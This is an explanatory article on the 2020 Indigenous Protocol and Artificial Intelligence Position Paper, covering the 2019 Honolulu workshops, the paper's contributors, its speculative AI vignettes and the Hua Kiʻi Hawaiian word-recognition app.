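# The 2020 Indigenous Protocol and Artificial Intelligence Position Paper: structure and contributors

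## What the paper is and how the 2019 workshops produced it

The *Indigenous Protocol and Artificial Intelligence Position Paper* (2020) is a collection of about 200 pages on how people might design artificial intelligence (AI) starting from the concerns and customs of Indigenous peoples. Jason Edward Lewis, a professor of computation arts at Concordia University in Montreal, edited it. The Indigenous Protocol and Artificial Intelligence Working Group, which dates from 2018, laid the foundation for its paper at two workshops in Honolulu in 2019. Most of the group's members are engineers, artists, historians or linguists who work with both Indigenous culture and digital technology. The cover is dated 30 January 2020.

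The Indigenous Protocol and Artificial Intelligence Position Paper contains design guidelines, essays, a story, poems, speculative designs and an account of a phone app, rather than arguing for one position as position papers usually do. The contributors write in the introduction that they have no unified voice to offer. They say that ways of knowing belong to particular peoples in particular territories, and that scholars who lumped those peoples together harmed them. None of the contributors claims to speak for a community, let alone for Indigenous peoples at large.

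### What is in it

Four sections follow the introduction. Guidelines is a single text. Contexts gives the background, Vignettes describes imagined AI built on the values of five peoples or groups of peoples, and Prototypes covers Hua Kiʻi, an app that gives the Hawaiian name for a photographed object.

| Section | Piece | Author and people | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidelines | Guidelines for Indigenous-centred AI Design v.1 | Unsigned (Working Group) | Design guidelines |
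| Contexts | Workshop Description | Unsigned (Working Group) | Record of the workshops |
| Contexts | AI: A New (R)evolution or the New Colonizer for Indigenous Peoples? | Hēmi Whaanga (Māori: Ngāti Kahungunu, Ngāi Tahu, Ngāti Mamoe, Waitaha) | Essay |
| Contexts | The IP AI Workshops as Future Imaginary | Jason Edward Lewis (Cherokee, Hawaiian, Samoan) | Essay |
| Vignettes | Gwiizens, the Old Lady and the Octopus Bag Device | Scott Benesiinaabandan (Anishinaabe) | Story with a speculative design |
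| Vignettes | Gifts of Dentalium and Fire | Ashley Cordes (Coquille) | Essay |
| Vignettes | Quartet | Jason Edward Lewis | Poems with a short description |
| Vignettes | How to Build Anything Ethically | Suzanne Kite (Lakota), in discussion with Corey Stover, Melita Stover Janis and Scott Benesiinaabandan | Essay with a building procedure |
| Vignettes | Wriggling Through Muddy Waters | Michelle Lee Brown (Euskaldun, i.e. Basque) | Essay with a speculative design |
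| Prototypes | Indigenous Protocols in Action | Caroline Running Wolf (Crow) and Noelani Arista (Kanaka Maoli, i.e. Native Hawaiian) | Case study |
| Prototypes | Indigenizing AI | Noelani Arista | Essay |
| Prototypes | Development Process for Hua Kiʻi and Next Steps | Caroline Running Wolf, Michael Running Wolf (Northern Cheyenne), Caleb Moses (Māori) and Joel Davison (Gadigal and Dunghutti) | Technical account |
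| Prototypes | Dreams of Kuanoʻo | Michael Running Wolf | Short story with a technical outlook |

That makes thirteen texts, but the introduction refers to fourteen contributions. The fourteenth may be the introduction itself.

Four appendices fill more than a third of the volume. One collects nineteen short blog posts and interviews by nineteen participants, and is the best place to see how their views differ. Another is a reading list that ranges from Indigenous philosophy and algorithmic bias to William Gibson's science fiction. The other two contain biographies and the workshop schedules.

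### Why "protocol"

The Working Group uses the title's word "protocol" in Indigenous contexts to mean guidelines for starting, maintaining and developing relationships with other people and with animals, rocks and wind. The word also means the right way to behave in a given activity. Protocol ranges from formal ceremony to how a grandchild behaves towards a grandparent, and each nation, and often each community, has its own.

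In computing, a protocol is an agreed standard that lets systems communicate, such as software with hardware, one application with another, or machines across a network. Such standards describe what a program must do to get its message through. They also prescribe, because their writers decide what counts as data, which operations are worth supporting and what a successful exchange looks like. The Working Group locates the cultural assumptions in those decisions.

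Laboratory scientists use the word "protocol" for the step-by-step instructions of an experiment. Melanie Cheung, a Māori neuroscientist who attended both workshops, had already combined this sense of the word with the Indigenous one in her own work. She grows cells from human brain tissue taken after death. In Māori culture the brain is sacred, and custom restricts contact with its tissue, so Cheung worked with elders to develop tikanga, or customary practices, that she could build into her scientific methods.

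The organisers wanted something similar for AI. An AI system contains many computing protocols, and each encodes somebody's idea of proper behaviour, so its designers might as well choose those ideas knowingly. The Working Group also holds that developers who believe they are making a product are in fact making a relationship, which they ought to look after. Cheung's example supports the more modest claim that a community's customs can govern how technical work proceeds, but it doesn't settle whether the resulting system is a party to a relationship. At the workshops, the question was whether AI systems should have a place in a community's existing circle of relationships and, if so, how to bring them in.

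### Where the idea came from

The introduction names two starting points among many. One was a one-day robotics workshop for twenty Indigenous children aged eight to twelve from a primary school in inner Sydney. Angie Abdilla, a Trawlwoolway woman who runs the consultancy Old Ways, New, held it in November 2014. *Indigenous Knowledge Systems and Pattern Thinking* (Abdilla and Fitch, 2017) describes how the children built wheeled robots from Lego kits, then drew a chalk map of Aboriginal Sydney in a courtyard, with the Eora Nation where they stood and the neighbouring Dharug, Dharawal and Guringai nations around it. They had to program their robots to cross the boundaries on the map. Abdilla used the crossings to compare the protocols by which people acknowledge that they are entering another nation's country with the protocols of code.

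Abdilla's larger claim concerns "pattern thinking", her term for an Indigenous way of understanding in which everything, including rocks and people, gets its meaning and place from its connections to everything else. Her co-author Robert Fitch, a non-Indigenous roboticist, found a parallel in his own field. A robot reduces its uncertainty by combining what it senses now with models built from earlier observations, and it may share those models with other robots. The keepers of oral knowledge likewise pass on earlier experience in a compressed form that others can trust. The teaching seems to have worked, since nearly every team got a robot running and the children asked to come back. Abdilla and Fitch only suggest that this approach could lead to better robots, describing a possible and hypothetical shift in design.

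The other starting point is the essay *Making Kin with the Machines* (Lewis, Arista and colleagues, 2018), which opens with the sentence "Man is neither height nor centre of creation." Noelani Arista, a historian at the University of Hawaiʻi at Mānoa, had been talking with Lewis about Hawaiian ways of thinking about technology. She forwarded him a call for essays responding to "Resisting Reduction", a manifesto by Joi Ito, then director of the MIT Media Lab. The artists Archer Pechawis (Plains Cree) and Suzanne Kite joined them as co-authors. The four objected to Ito's decision to put human flourishing first. Many Indigenous peoples already count animals, winds and mountains as kin and have customs for dealing with them. Lewis and colleagues argue that as machines come to behave more like sentient beings, people must consider where machines fit in that network of kin.

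The Working Group complained that none of the AI ethics declarations issued in 2017 and 2018 by Montreal, Toronto, the European Union and the engineers' association IEEE questioned the assumption that humans come first.

The main funder of the workshops was the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), a research charity that had put out an international call for workshops on AI and society. Arista suggested Abdilla as a collaborator, along with ʻŌiwi Parker Jones, a Kanaka Maoli researcher at Oxford who works on brains and machine learning. Abdilla, Parker Jones and Lewis applied with D. Fox Harrell, a professor of digital media and AI at MIT, and CIFAR funded them in the first round of its AI & Society program. Canada's Social Sciences and Humanities Research Council added a grant. Abdilla's consultancy, Old Ways, New, and Lewis's research group, the Initiative for Indigenous Futures,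 also contributed, and the University of Hawaiʻi at Mānoa lent rooms. Old Ways, New says it co-founded and funded the Working Group in 2018, which is accurate, though it was not the main funder. Facebook supported the AI & Society program. One participant, Keoni Mahelona, wrote in his blog post that he did not trust "the Big Five" to build AI.

### Who came, and why to Honolulu

Lewis, Abdilla and Parker Jones organised the first workshop with Arista, Kite and Michelle Lee Brown, a doctoral student in Indigenous politics. Choosing whom to invite took about a year. The organisers weighed profession, community work, gender, geography and career stage. They made sure to invite many artists, because art is a main way of passing on knowledge in many Indigenous communities and because they wanted people who were good at imagining things.

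The organisers insisted on an Indigenous majority, with a few non-Indigenous collaborators. They wanted an internal conversation first because Indigenous voices tend to get lost in "global" policy discussions and outsiders have a record of taking only the parts of Indigenous knowledge that suit them. Peter-Lucas Jones, who manages a Māori tribal broadcaster, was used to being invited to Indigenous conferences organised by non-Indigenous people. He said in his interview that he expected more of this meeting because its hosts already understood colonisation.

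Sources disagree on how many people attended. The Working Group says thirty-five accepted the invitation, but its list for the first workshop has thirty-four names. The biographies include two people, Pechawis and Tyson Seto-Mook, who appear on neither workshop's list. Old Ways, New writes of "Forty Indigenous technologists", which is higher than either count and also inaccurate as a description, since the list includes two CIFAR staff members and many people who are not technologists. Accounts also differ on which communities were represented. Davidson (2020), announcing the paper for CIFAR, lists Anishinaabe and Mohawk participants. The workshop description omits them, although Benesiinaabandan and the Mohawk artist Skawennati both attended. Davidson also includes Harrell in the leadership team, while the workshop schedules name only Lewis, Abdilla and Parker Jones as the founding organisers.

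The workshops took place in Hawaiʻi partly because three of the founders had ties there. Arista comes from Oʻahu. Parker Jones grew up on the island of Hawaiʻi, in the first generation to attend Hawaiian-language immersion schools. Lewis belongs to the Kanaka Maoli diaspora; a family elsewhere adopted him as an infant, and he has been reconnecting with the culture since 2014. These ties also made it possible to organize the workshops at fairly short notice. Hawaiʻi is also about halfway from North America to Australia and New Zealand, so no group had to do most of the traveling.

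The organisers also had cultural reasons for choosing Hawaiʻi. Hawaiians describe their history as one of exploration and invention, and the colonial picture of Indigenous people as unfit for modern technology has had less influence there than elsewhere. The introduction adds, plausibly but without giving a figure, that Hawaiʻi has one of the world's largest concentrations of Indigenous programmers and engineers.

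### The first workshop: from one question to five themes

The core question of the workshops was, "From an Indigenous perspective, what should our relationship with AI be?" The organisers had asked beforehand for short texts on AI's future, and the answers show that people started with very different views.

Michael Running Wolf, a computer scientist, was the most hopeful. He wrote that one could put together a decent machine-learning computer for under $1,000, mine an archive of Hawaiian newspapers for text, and train a chatbot on it. He concluded that machine learning "will be leveraged against us or by us". Mahelona thought the future looked bad, because serious AI needed data and computing power that only the richest companies could afford. Yet his employer, the small Māori non-profit Te Hiku Media, had already built speech recognition for the Māori language from recordings its community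 had entrusted to it. The two men were partly talking about different things, since Running Wolf meant a useful tool for one language and Mahelona meant the AI of the big laboratories. Cheung asked whether the money would do more good if it were spent on Indigenous health or the environment instead.

They also differed over what AI is. Mahelona quoted Jones's description of it as a puppet that people control with their data and knowledge. Moses, a data scientist, called it a tool for creating things. Kekuhi Kealiʻikanakaʻoleohaililani, a Hawaiian educator and chanter, would name the minerals and electricity in the machine and tell its creation story, so that people could relate to it almost as family. The position paper presents both the puppet and kinship views without reconciling them.

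Parker Jones asked what "Indigenous AI" could mean. If it means AI made *by* Indigenous people, then any new neural network component he invented would count, whatever its purpose. If it means AI *for* Indigenous communities, any company could build a product for an Indigenous language and claim the label. He preferred AI *in dialogue with* a community, because the community then decides what counts. This definition stops a company from claiming the label without a community's agreement, but it leaves open who may give that agreement, which matters in a project whose members all decline to speak for their communities.

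The workshop opened on 1 March 2019 at Ka Waiwai, a Hawaiian cultural centre. Ty Tengan welcomed the participants to Hawaiian territory with an ʻawa ceremony, in which they shared the drink of that name. A session on protecting cultural knowledge followed the introductions, and the schedule included the subject twice more. Many people worried that outsiders would misuse what they heard. The group agreed that its audio recordings would stay internal and that every participant would review the position paper before publication to make sure it revealed nothing meant to stay within the group.

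In the afternoon, five groups did an exercise designed by Brown. Each group imagined a gathering of its own community 50 to 100 years in the future, where people interact with an object or being that connects them to AI. The groups considered what it would be made of, how people would engage with it, and how it would connect to their past and present. The participants used the results, along with the texts sent in beforehand, to draw up a long, untidy list of interests. They sorted the list into seven clusters: ethics; purpose; the ontologies (accounts of what exists) on which designers build systems; access and power; governance; prototypes; and "AI as…", completed with words such as medicine, archive and helper.

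On 2 March the participants moved to a visualisation laboratory at the university. Kealiʻikanakaʻoleohaililani taught them a chant, *E Hō Mai*, to clear their minds. Seven groups then took one cluster each, and together they reduced the seven clusters to five themes.

Hardware and Software Sovereignty argues that a community should control the AI systems it uses, so that it can trust them to help it meet its responsibilities. How to Build Anything Ethically is about building systems oneself, in keeping with ideas of kinship with non-humans. Language, Landscape, and Culture starts from the view that languages grow out of particular territories, and argues that designers should build respect for territory into an AI system's foundations so that the system helps people care for land instead of exploiting it.

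Art Practice as Value Practice gives artists a working role, since developers can't implement a community's values until someone shows them what those values would look like in a machine. AI as Skabe takes its name from the Anishinaabe *oskabewis*, a ceremonial helper who is unobtrusive and highly respected. The participants placed this helper, who gives support and is owed something in return, between the artificial slave of *Blade Runner* and the artificial tyrant of *The Terminator*.

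### The residency and the book

The second workshop, a writing retreat in two private houses in the Kahala area of Honolulu, began on 26 May 2019. The workshop description gives its end date as 2 June, but the printed schedule stops at 1 June, and Lewis remembered the retreat lasting ten days. Lewis, Arista, Kite and Brown organised it. Thirteen people took part. On most days they wrote from nine to four, then reviewed one another's progress for an hour before dinner.

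They worked in three groups. One built the Hua Kiʻi app, another wrote the vignettes, and the third supplied the context and organised the paper as a whole. Their work became three of the paper's four sections, and the fourth, the Guidelines, had no group of its own. By the end, most pieces were in rough draft. All the vignette writers except Cordes are on the list of residents.

Lewis edited the volume, with Mikhel Proulx as managing editor and Kite and Brown as assistant editors. Whaanga, Cheung and Arista advised. Three artists supplied pictures. Kari Noe, a Kanaka Maoli animator and computer science student, illustrated the vignettes in close discussion with their authors. Sergio Garzon, a Colombian-born artist living in Honolulu, and Kūpono Duncan, a Kanaka Maoli muralist, drew during the first workshop as people talked, and their drawings informed the discussion.

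Lewis's essay in the Contexts section treats the workshops as a "future imaginary", a shared picture of a future that people can work towards. He borrows the phrase "practicing the future together" from the writer adrienne maree brown, and structures the essay around a refrain that follows the future from its beginning, through sketching and prototyping, to its arrival. Between the refrains, he reports what participants proposed. Hawaiian participants described the permissions and thanks involved in each stage of making a fishing net as a model for making hardware and software. Māori participants imagined holographic aunties who would help pass knowledge on to grandchildren.

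Lewis's main argument is that culture has shaped every layer of the computing stack, from silicon and circuits up through machine code and programming languages, so a different culture could shape each layer differently. He imagines a programming language written in Crow, an operating system by Cheyenne computer scientists, and pattern recognition systems that learn using Aboriginal techniques for making songlines, the sung routes that map Australia.

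Lewis's essay is an organiser's account of his own event. It describes the participants exchanging ideas but never disagreeing, although the blog posts in the same volume show that they did. Lewis also does not explain what a programmer could do in a Crow language that is hard to do in an existing one, and his argument needs at least one such example to be more than suggestive. He is more persuasive about the questions the participants asked one another: who will make these devices, how communities will treat them, and whether they will still be there for the seventh generation. He writes that those who had worked in the technology industry were relieved to be asking these questions.

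## Five imagined AI systems: the vignettes

In the Vignettes section, five workshop participants answer those questions by imagining AI systems. Kari Noe drew most of the systems as things a person could hold, wear or swim beside. None of them existed when the paper came out. A small team could start programming Brown's or Cordes's now, but Benesiinaabandan's and Lewis's depend on technology nobody has invented. Kite describes a method of building more than a particular machine.

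### A computer held in the mouth

Scott Benesiinaabandan's *Gwiizens, the Old Lady and the Octopus Bag Device* combines a technical sketch with a story in the style of the Anishinaabe sacred stories. The device in the sketch sits between the molars and the cheek, where it can reach the wearer's DNA, which it uses to store data and compute. It sends vibrations through the jawbone and scents through extensions in the nostrils. To share data, the wearer uses the left arm, on the side of the heart, as in a teaching about how to offer tobacco.

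Benesiinaabandan gives two reasons for using DNA. A computer that runs on the body would take nothing from the land. And because everyone's DNA differs, each person's system would differ too, which he thinks would give people more security and sovereignty than one operating system for all. Researchers have stored files in synthetic DNA, so part of the idea has a real basis. He also expects wearers to reach memories, stories and songs as far back as their DNA goes, but inherited DNA doesn't hold those. Relatives also share much of their DNA, which weakens the security argument, because anyone who broke into one device would learn something about a whole family.

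In the story, a boy's village falls sick. In the forest he meets an old woman with sharp teeth, singing in a language he almost recognises. She carries an octopus bag, an eight-tabbed pouch in which Algonquian-speaking peoples once kept medicines or fire-making tools. She takes out a shining object and tells him it will cure his people if he can pin her to the ground in three tries. If he fails, she will eat him. A frog gives him a medicine for the first fight, but it doesn't work. For the second, a wolf helps by watching for the moment she turns her back, but she can see in every direction and the boy lands in wolf dung. He comes to the third fight exhausted, throws down the knife, arrowheads and moccasins his family gave him, and collapses. When he wakes, she has gone, the bag hangs from his shoulders, and he can now understand the song, which asks the great mystery for kindness.

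The boy receives the device as a gift after strength and cunning have failed him, and any design advice in the piece is about how people should receive a technology. The story also hints at what he gives up for it, since he can barely remember his family's faces as he drops their presents. Benesiinaabandan doesn't comment on this, and he ends the story before anyone uses the device, so readers never learn whether it cures the village.

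His later work concerns language. In *Speaking With Your Cat* (Chavarría and Benesiinaabandan, 2024), he tells the artist S.A. Chavarría that he once asked ChatGPT for a birthday greeting to a Lakota friend, then tried the same in Anishinaabemowin, the Anishinaabe language. Both times he got real words that made no sense together, similar to the old woman's almost recognisable song. He suggests small language models with algorithms designed around morphemes, the units of meaning from which Anishinaabemowin builds long words. His test is several generations of models old, so it is weak evidence about current chatbots. The risk he noticed remains, though, because learners are the most likely to ask for such a text and the least able to spot gibberish.

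### A child and three AIs

Lewis's *Quartet* consists of poems and a short prose sketch of a Kanaka Maoli child who grows up with three AIs. The child wears them as jewellery made of kukui nuts, which glow according to how hard each AI is working.

AKO-akamai is named after the Hawaiian for a seeker of knowledge and the initials of *aloha ʻāina* (love of the land), *kuleana* (responsibility) and *ʻohana* (family). It assumes that the world is abundant, and its first duty is to keep it abundant for later generations. Aanissin is based on Leroy Little Bear and Ryan Heavy Head's account of the Blackfoot language, in which everything is an event in flux and speakers need not separate an actor from an action. This AI perceives past, present and future as a single four-dimensional volume. Heʻe, the octopus, translates between the other two. It has eight largely independent modules and a central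 processor that exchanges suggestions with them but doesn't command them.

Lewis gives the order in which a decision would pass between the three AIs, but he doesn't work through an example. Suppose the child asks whether to fish on a certain reef today. Aanissin would perceive the reef as one long event that includes past catches and storms as well as future spawning seasons. Heʻe would sort through all this and pass on what matters here and now, perhaps that the fish are about to spawn. AKO-akamai would weigh that against the family's need for food and its own duty to the reef, then suggest taking two fish or waiting a month. The child could accept the suggestion or keep talking, since all four are in constant dialogue.

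The design is based on the idea that several AIs with different assumptions may reach better decisions than one, and Lewis credits part of this idea to the science fiction writer Alastair Reynolds. Heʻe is the weak point because AKO-akamai gets only the information that Heʻe lets through. This makes Heʻe the most powerful member of the quartet, even though its design isn't based on any community's values. Lewis also doesn't explain what happens when the AIs disagree, although their potential to disagree is the main reason to have three of them. And because each set of AIs would develop with its own child, a community that had tested one quartet couldn't assume that the next would behave the same way.

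The poems suggest how alien these minds would be. One is almost entirely dots, another lists coordinates under invented names, and in the last, an eight-armed speaker takes in data faster than it can put anything into words.

### An eel that refuses to teach

Michelle Lee Brown begins *Wriggling Through Muddy Waters* by explaining that Basques used to call the young European eel *txitxardin*. Sellers in national and international markets thought the word was too hard to pronounce and replaced it with *angula*. Brown counts the change among the breaks in a relationship between Basques and eels that goes back well over a thousand years.

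Brown's first design, which she described in a blog post before the workshops, was a living, eel-shaped machine. It would gather information from algae, plankton and fish, then slide into its human partner's arm, pass on what it had learned, and draw nutrients and an electrical charge in exchange. Its casing would contain kelp and the mineral remains of the partner's ancestor, and would eventually decay. Brown was reacting against electronics that soon go out of date but have casings that last for decades. At the second workshop, she moved the eel into virtual reality because nobody could yet build a physical one.

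*Eel Elder VR* starts the player in deep, murky water. The program tracks the phase of the moon, the season, the player's place on the globe and whether the player moves clockwise or anticlockwise. Each combination has its own set of teachings, from which the program picks one at random. The eel speaks only Basque. The player has to remember the words and find out elsewhere what they mean, partly because Brown thinks the teachings are too valuable to give in both Basque and English in one place.

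A player who arrives at the wrong phase of the moon sees fish but not the eel. If the player knows some of the song that attracts the eel and sings it, the eel comes close and circles as a reward, but stays away from the player's arm, where a lesson would begin. If the player then raises the arm to force a start, the eel shakes its head, clicks goodbye and leaves. A moon shimmers briefly as a hint to check the calendar, and the player can stay and practise naming fish.

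That session could run on a calendar, a location and a list of rules, without machine learning. The simplicity is an advantage, because members of a community could read the rules and correct them. It also means that the eel's refusal is really the designer's decision. Brown treats the right time for a teaching as part of the teaching, whereas most developers want their product available at any hour.

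Brown's rules for leaving the game are harder to defend. The player asks to stop with a gesture, the eel decides whether stopping is proper, and a player who quits without a proper goodbye may find no eel next time. Brown cares a great deal about consent between people and machines, so it is odd that the player needs permission to leave. The game could teach the goodbye without punishing players who skip it.

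An undated Initiative for Indigenous Futures biography, *Michelle Lee Brown*, lists a virtual-reality project on water, eels and relationality as work in progress. Brown (2025) returned to the project's themes of intimacy and consent in a written work, *Discomfortingly Consensual SF*.

### A currency with an AI treasurer

Ashley Cordes opens *Gifts of Dentalium and Fire* with a legend of the Pacific Northwest coast in which animals carry fire into a cold, dark world, a little at a time. The fire brings warmth but also spreads disease. Cordes concludes that Indigenous people should help make new technologies and guard against the harm they bring.

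Cordes's proposal pairs AI with a blockchain, a shared record of transactions kept on many computers. Each new block of entries carries a digital fingerprint of the block before it, so it is hard to alter an old entry without breaking the chain. The AI would make decisions and the blockchain would record them, so members could trace how a decision was made. Cordes wants the system to serve what the Coquille Nation of Oregon calls trust and care, which includes looking after elders, educating children and practising potlatch, the ceremonial giving that she describes as the nation's banking system. Self-government matters here because the United States dissolved the tribe in 1954 and restored it only in 1989.

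Cordes gives three main examples. In the first, a share of every purchase in the nation's own cryptocurrency goes into a community fund. The AI helps set the percentage, proposes programmes to fund, checks voters' identities and looks for fraud, while the blockchain records the decisions and distributes the coins. In the second, the AI decides who gets a loan from a common pot, using family lineage or volunteer hours in place of a conventional credit history. The third is a currency that works only on tribal land, so that money stays with local businesses. Because people can easily fake a GPS position, Cordes would estimate a user's location from the time it takes to travel between two points. An accomplice on the reservation could presumably still pass payments along for someone outside it.

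Cordes acknowledges the risks. Cryptocurrencies are volatile and face legal hurdles, and a nation may have more pressing social needs. Her scheme could help people on the many reservations without a bank branch, but only if they have computers, reliable internet and training. Bitcoin and similar currencies add new blocks through mining, in which computers compete to solve a calculation. Mining uses enormous amounts of electricity, and AI also needs a lot of computing power. She suggests using the waste heat.

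A nation could avoid most of the mining cost by appointing its own record-keepers. But everyone would then have to trust those record-keepers, which removes much of the reason to use a blockchain instead of an ordinary, well-audited database.

A bigger difficulty is that blockchain records are designed to be permanent. The paper's guidelines demand control over data, which ought to include the right to withdraw it. The usual compromise is to keep personal information in a separate database and put only a digital fingerprint of it on the chain. The community can then delete the information, but it loses the evidence that would explain the AI's decision. Cordes's scheme is meant to provide a traceable history of decisions, and it can't fully do that while allowing people to withdraw their data. Rules for public spending could safely go on a permanent ledger, but a member's loan application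 shouldn't.

Lineage is a poor basis for credit because nobody chooses their family, and adoption or removal can leave people unable to prove their lineage. The case for it is that relatives sometimes stand behind one another's debts and that ordinary lenders have treated Indigenous borrowers badly. But Cordes warns in her essay that a financial AI may need to treat a borrower's race as junk data because it leads to biased lending, and lineage is uncomfortably close to race. People can at least change how many hours they volunteer, though counting those hours favours people with free time who live nearby. Cordes herself grew up outside Los Angeles, where her family had lived for three generations, according to Lincoln (2025) in *Ashley Cordes Is Indigenizing the Algorithm*. Lineage could reasonably determine who may apply to a tribal fund, but it shouldn't be used to rank the applicants.

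Cordes returns to these questions in her 2025 book *Indigenous Currencies*, where she asks how cryptocurrencies might help build tribal sovereignty. Lincoln lists working projects that she admires, among them IndigiDAO, a financial cooperative whose members decide together how to redistribute resources, a role that Cordes's 2020 essay partly gave to AI.

Her most recent assessment is more guarded. In *Indigenous Perspectives on Digital Trade*, Cordes and Sane (2026) write that MazaCoin, a cryptocurrency briefly associated with the Oglala Lakota Nation, ran into volatility, low adoption and uncertain regulation. They also describe a proposed blockchain that would let communities manage their own genomic data, and add that researchers have not fully assessed the long-term effects of storing data this permanently. They recommend, among other things, that trade agreements require free, prior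 and informed consent before Indigenous data moves.

### Building a computer like a sweat lodge

Suzanne Kite wrote *How to Build Anything Ethically* in discussion with her cousin Corey Stover, her aunt Melita Stover Janis and Benesiinaabandan. She draws on her family's teachings. In Lakota terms, doing something in a Good Way means following the protocols that respect everyone it affects, human or not, and looking seven generations ahead. Kite's model is a sweat lodge, where people pour water over heated stones for purification and prayer. She chose it because builders who follow every step can be sure they have acted well. She presents these steps alongside those for building a computer that would house an AI.

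| Step | Sweat lodge | Computer |
|---|---|---|
| Apprenticeship | Tend the fire for someone else; build your own only after a vision | Study with knowledge keepers in computing, ethics and mining |
| Need | Purification, prayer, medicine | A home for an AI program |
| Stakeholders | Stones, plants, animals, people, spirits | Communities that mine, transport, build and use; the materials and their surroundings |
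| Raw materials | Willow, rock, cloth and buffalo hide, with an offering for each | Fair wages, repair of the land, eventually no mined materials |
| Construction | A prayer at each crossing of the willow poles | Circuits with a symbolic as well as a working layout |
| Internal components | The fire that heats the stones | The processor and memory, where the builder locates the AI |
| Waking up | Singers wake the spirits of the rocks | The programmer starts the software |
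| Algorithm | The songs, their words and their order | Code, training data and interfaces |
| Transformation | Water to steam, willow to ash | Electric current to signs people can read |
| Announcement | A feast for the spirit | A name, and a presentation to the stakeholders |
| Death | Reuse, burning or return to the earth | Repair, reuse and recycling, with the makers still responsible |

The computer is only one of eight streams of protocol that Kite thinks must come together in an ethical AI. The others include data collection, the design of a programming language and oversight. She adds a list of questions for use in any stream: which elders to consult, who is affected, how the owners of raw materials are paid and what the payment does to them, and how the device will end. Surprisingly, the list doesn't include whether the device is needed, although need is the second step in building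 a lodge. Kite says the computer is needed to house an AI, but this leaves open whether the AI is needed.

A company could do much of this tomorrow. It could consult, map the people its supply chain affects, pay fair wages, publish what it has built and why, and design for repair. Tobacco offerings and symbolic circuits are also feasible, though they would mean little without people who know the protocol. Kite says that some of her ideas aren't possible yet, some need investment in research, and others would require a radical change in how technology companies operate. She doesn't sort the steps into these groups, but materials are clearly the main obstacle. She wants devices that use nothing newly extracted and, eventually, nothing mined at all. Stover's rule for willows is to leave alone whatever can't grow back in a reasonable time, which would rule out all metal ore. Kite also holds that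 nobody can make AI ethically until its physical parts are ethical, so no existing AI meets her standard.

That strictness makes her procedure less useful as a checklist, but it can still be used to find what a maker has ignored. *Digital technology for people* (Steen, 2025) uses the lodge as one of four examples designers might learn from, and CUNY's teaching page *Ethics* builds a class activity around a talk Kite gave under the essay's title. Kite now directs a centre at Bard College in New York State where, according to Kraft's *Lakota-Led AI Research Explores Ethics Through Indigenous Knowledge*, she combines AI research with hide tanning, beadwork and the study of dreams.

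### Kin, elder or instrument

All five authors care about what an AI is made of and where it sits, whether in a mouth, a nutshell, an eel, a string of shells or a box of refined stone. They also think its users owe something in return, but differ on who is owed.

Cordes goes furthest in treating the AI as kin. She and Noe designed a necklace as a gift to AIs, through which they might let out their "stories/data/dreams". It is made of dentalium, the tusk-shaped shells that her nation uses as currency. Cordes writes that AIs need clean data, security, a comfortable temperature and a capacity for fulfilment. Any computer needs the first three to work well, and people can provide them without believing that it is conscious. Only a capacity for fulfilment would mean that things can go well or badly for the AI itself, and Cordes offers no evidence for it except that humans and machines process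 information in similar ways.

Lewis gives his AIs genealogies and a shared childhood with the boy, which makes them something like siblings. Brown's AI is an elder with the authority to say no, but it has that standing because it takes the form of an eel, and eels were already kin. Benesiinaabandan's device computes with the wearer's DNA, so it is hard to call it a separate relative. In that vignette, the boy's relationship is with the old woman and the mystery behind her gift.

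Kite co-wrote the 2018 essay that proposed making kin with machines, but in the vignette she asks readers at what point they begin to respect the computer's materials, and says she isn't asking them to think of the computer as sacred. By March 2025 she was describing AI as a vessel or instrument and not a collaborator, according to ArtReview's *Kite*. The same profile describes the stones she arranges into musical scores as teachers and relatives. Her position is the easiest of the five for a sceptic to accept, because the duties to miners and damaged land hold even if AI is only a tool.

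## Hua Kiʻi: a Hawaiian-language app begun in one week

At the May 2019 retreat, while other participants wrote vignettes about imagined machines, a group of six called Team Prototype built one from existing parts. They met in the living room of the Gingerbread House, a 1920s Tudor-style home. As they introduced themselves, they found that all six were already working to revive their own peoples' languages. They decided to treat the week as a hackathon, programming together to make a tool for that work.

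### Six people and one language

Joel Davison, a software engineer, designed the interface. Caleb Moses built the word list used to translate English labels into Hawaiian. Michael Running Wolf set up the image recogniser and wrote the code connecting it to the rest of the app. Caroline Running Wolf managed the project, held daily meetings, recorded decisions and helped substantially with the interface. Noelani Arista supplied and corrected the Hawaiian with Isaac ʻIkaʻaka Nāhuewai Pang, a musician and master's student at the University of Hawaiʻi at Hilo.

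The team considered Crow, Gadigal and Northern Cheyenne but chose Hawaiian out of respect for the people on whose land they were meeting. The choice was also practical, since two of the six members spoke Hawaiian well and several Hawaiian dictionaries were already online.

Arista and Nāhuewai took part as knowledge keepers, people trained in a community's language and customs whom the community trusts to look after both. On other projects, they had been "cultural consultants", which too often meant certifying a commercial product as traditional after others had designed it. Here they helped choose the project and stayed with it until the demonstration video. Arista wants this involvement because no school trains people in both customary knowledge and computing. Unless the two kinds of expert work together, developers who are "trained to code, but not trained to know" will decide what the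 software contains.

The team's own account is the only evidence of how equally they shared the work. It describes Nāhuewai as central throughout, but the volume credits him as an illustrator and not as an author of any of the four Prototypes texts.

He named the app *Hua Kiʻi*. *Hua* is short for *hua ʻōlelo*, "word", and also means "fruit" or "seed". *Kiʻi* means "image", and also "to fetch" or "to pluck". A beginner can read the name as "word picture", while a more fluent speaker sees ripe fruit that will fall and go to waste if nobody picks it.

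### From photograph to Hawaiian word

To find the Hawaiian name for a fire hydrant, a user opens the app's web page on her phone, taps a camera icon and takes a picture. The phone sends the picture to a server running MobileNet, a compact image recogniser that can identify up to 90 kinds of object. Its developers had trained it on COCO (Common Objects in Context), a public collection of everyday photographs with English labels. MobileNet returns the label "fire hydrant" and a confidence percentage. The program then looks up the label in a table, finds *paipu kinai ahi*, roughly "pipe for putting out fire", and sends the Hawaiian phrase back to the phone.

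The app uses Hawaiian only in its last step. This made it quick to build and easy to adapt, because a new language needs only a new table. It also means the app cannot name anything that is not on the English list.

The team spent an afternoon comparing image recognisers, all based on English. One with 1,000 categories could identify a dog's breed but couldn't label it simply "dog", and it had too many subcategories to translate in a week. A set of only 90 labels was small enough for two people to check every word.

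Moses wrote a program that searched the University of Hawaiʻi at Hilo's online dictionary for each label. Arista and Nāhuewai corrected the results and filled the gaps. They found no Hawaiian word for "ski," so someone would have to invent one, as speakers of any living language can. A Hawaiian speaker listing 90 useful objects would probably not have started with skis.

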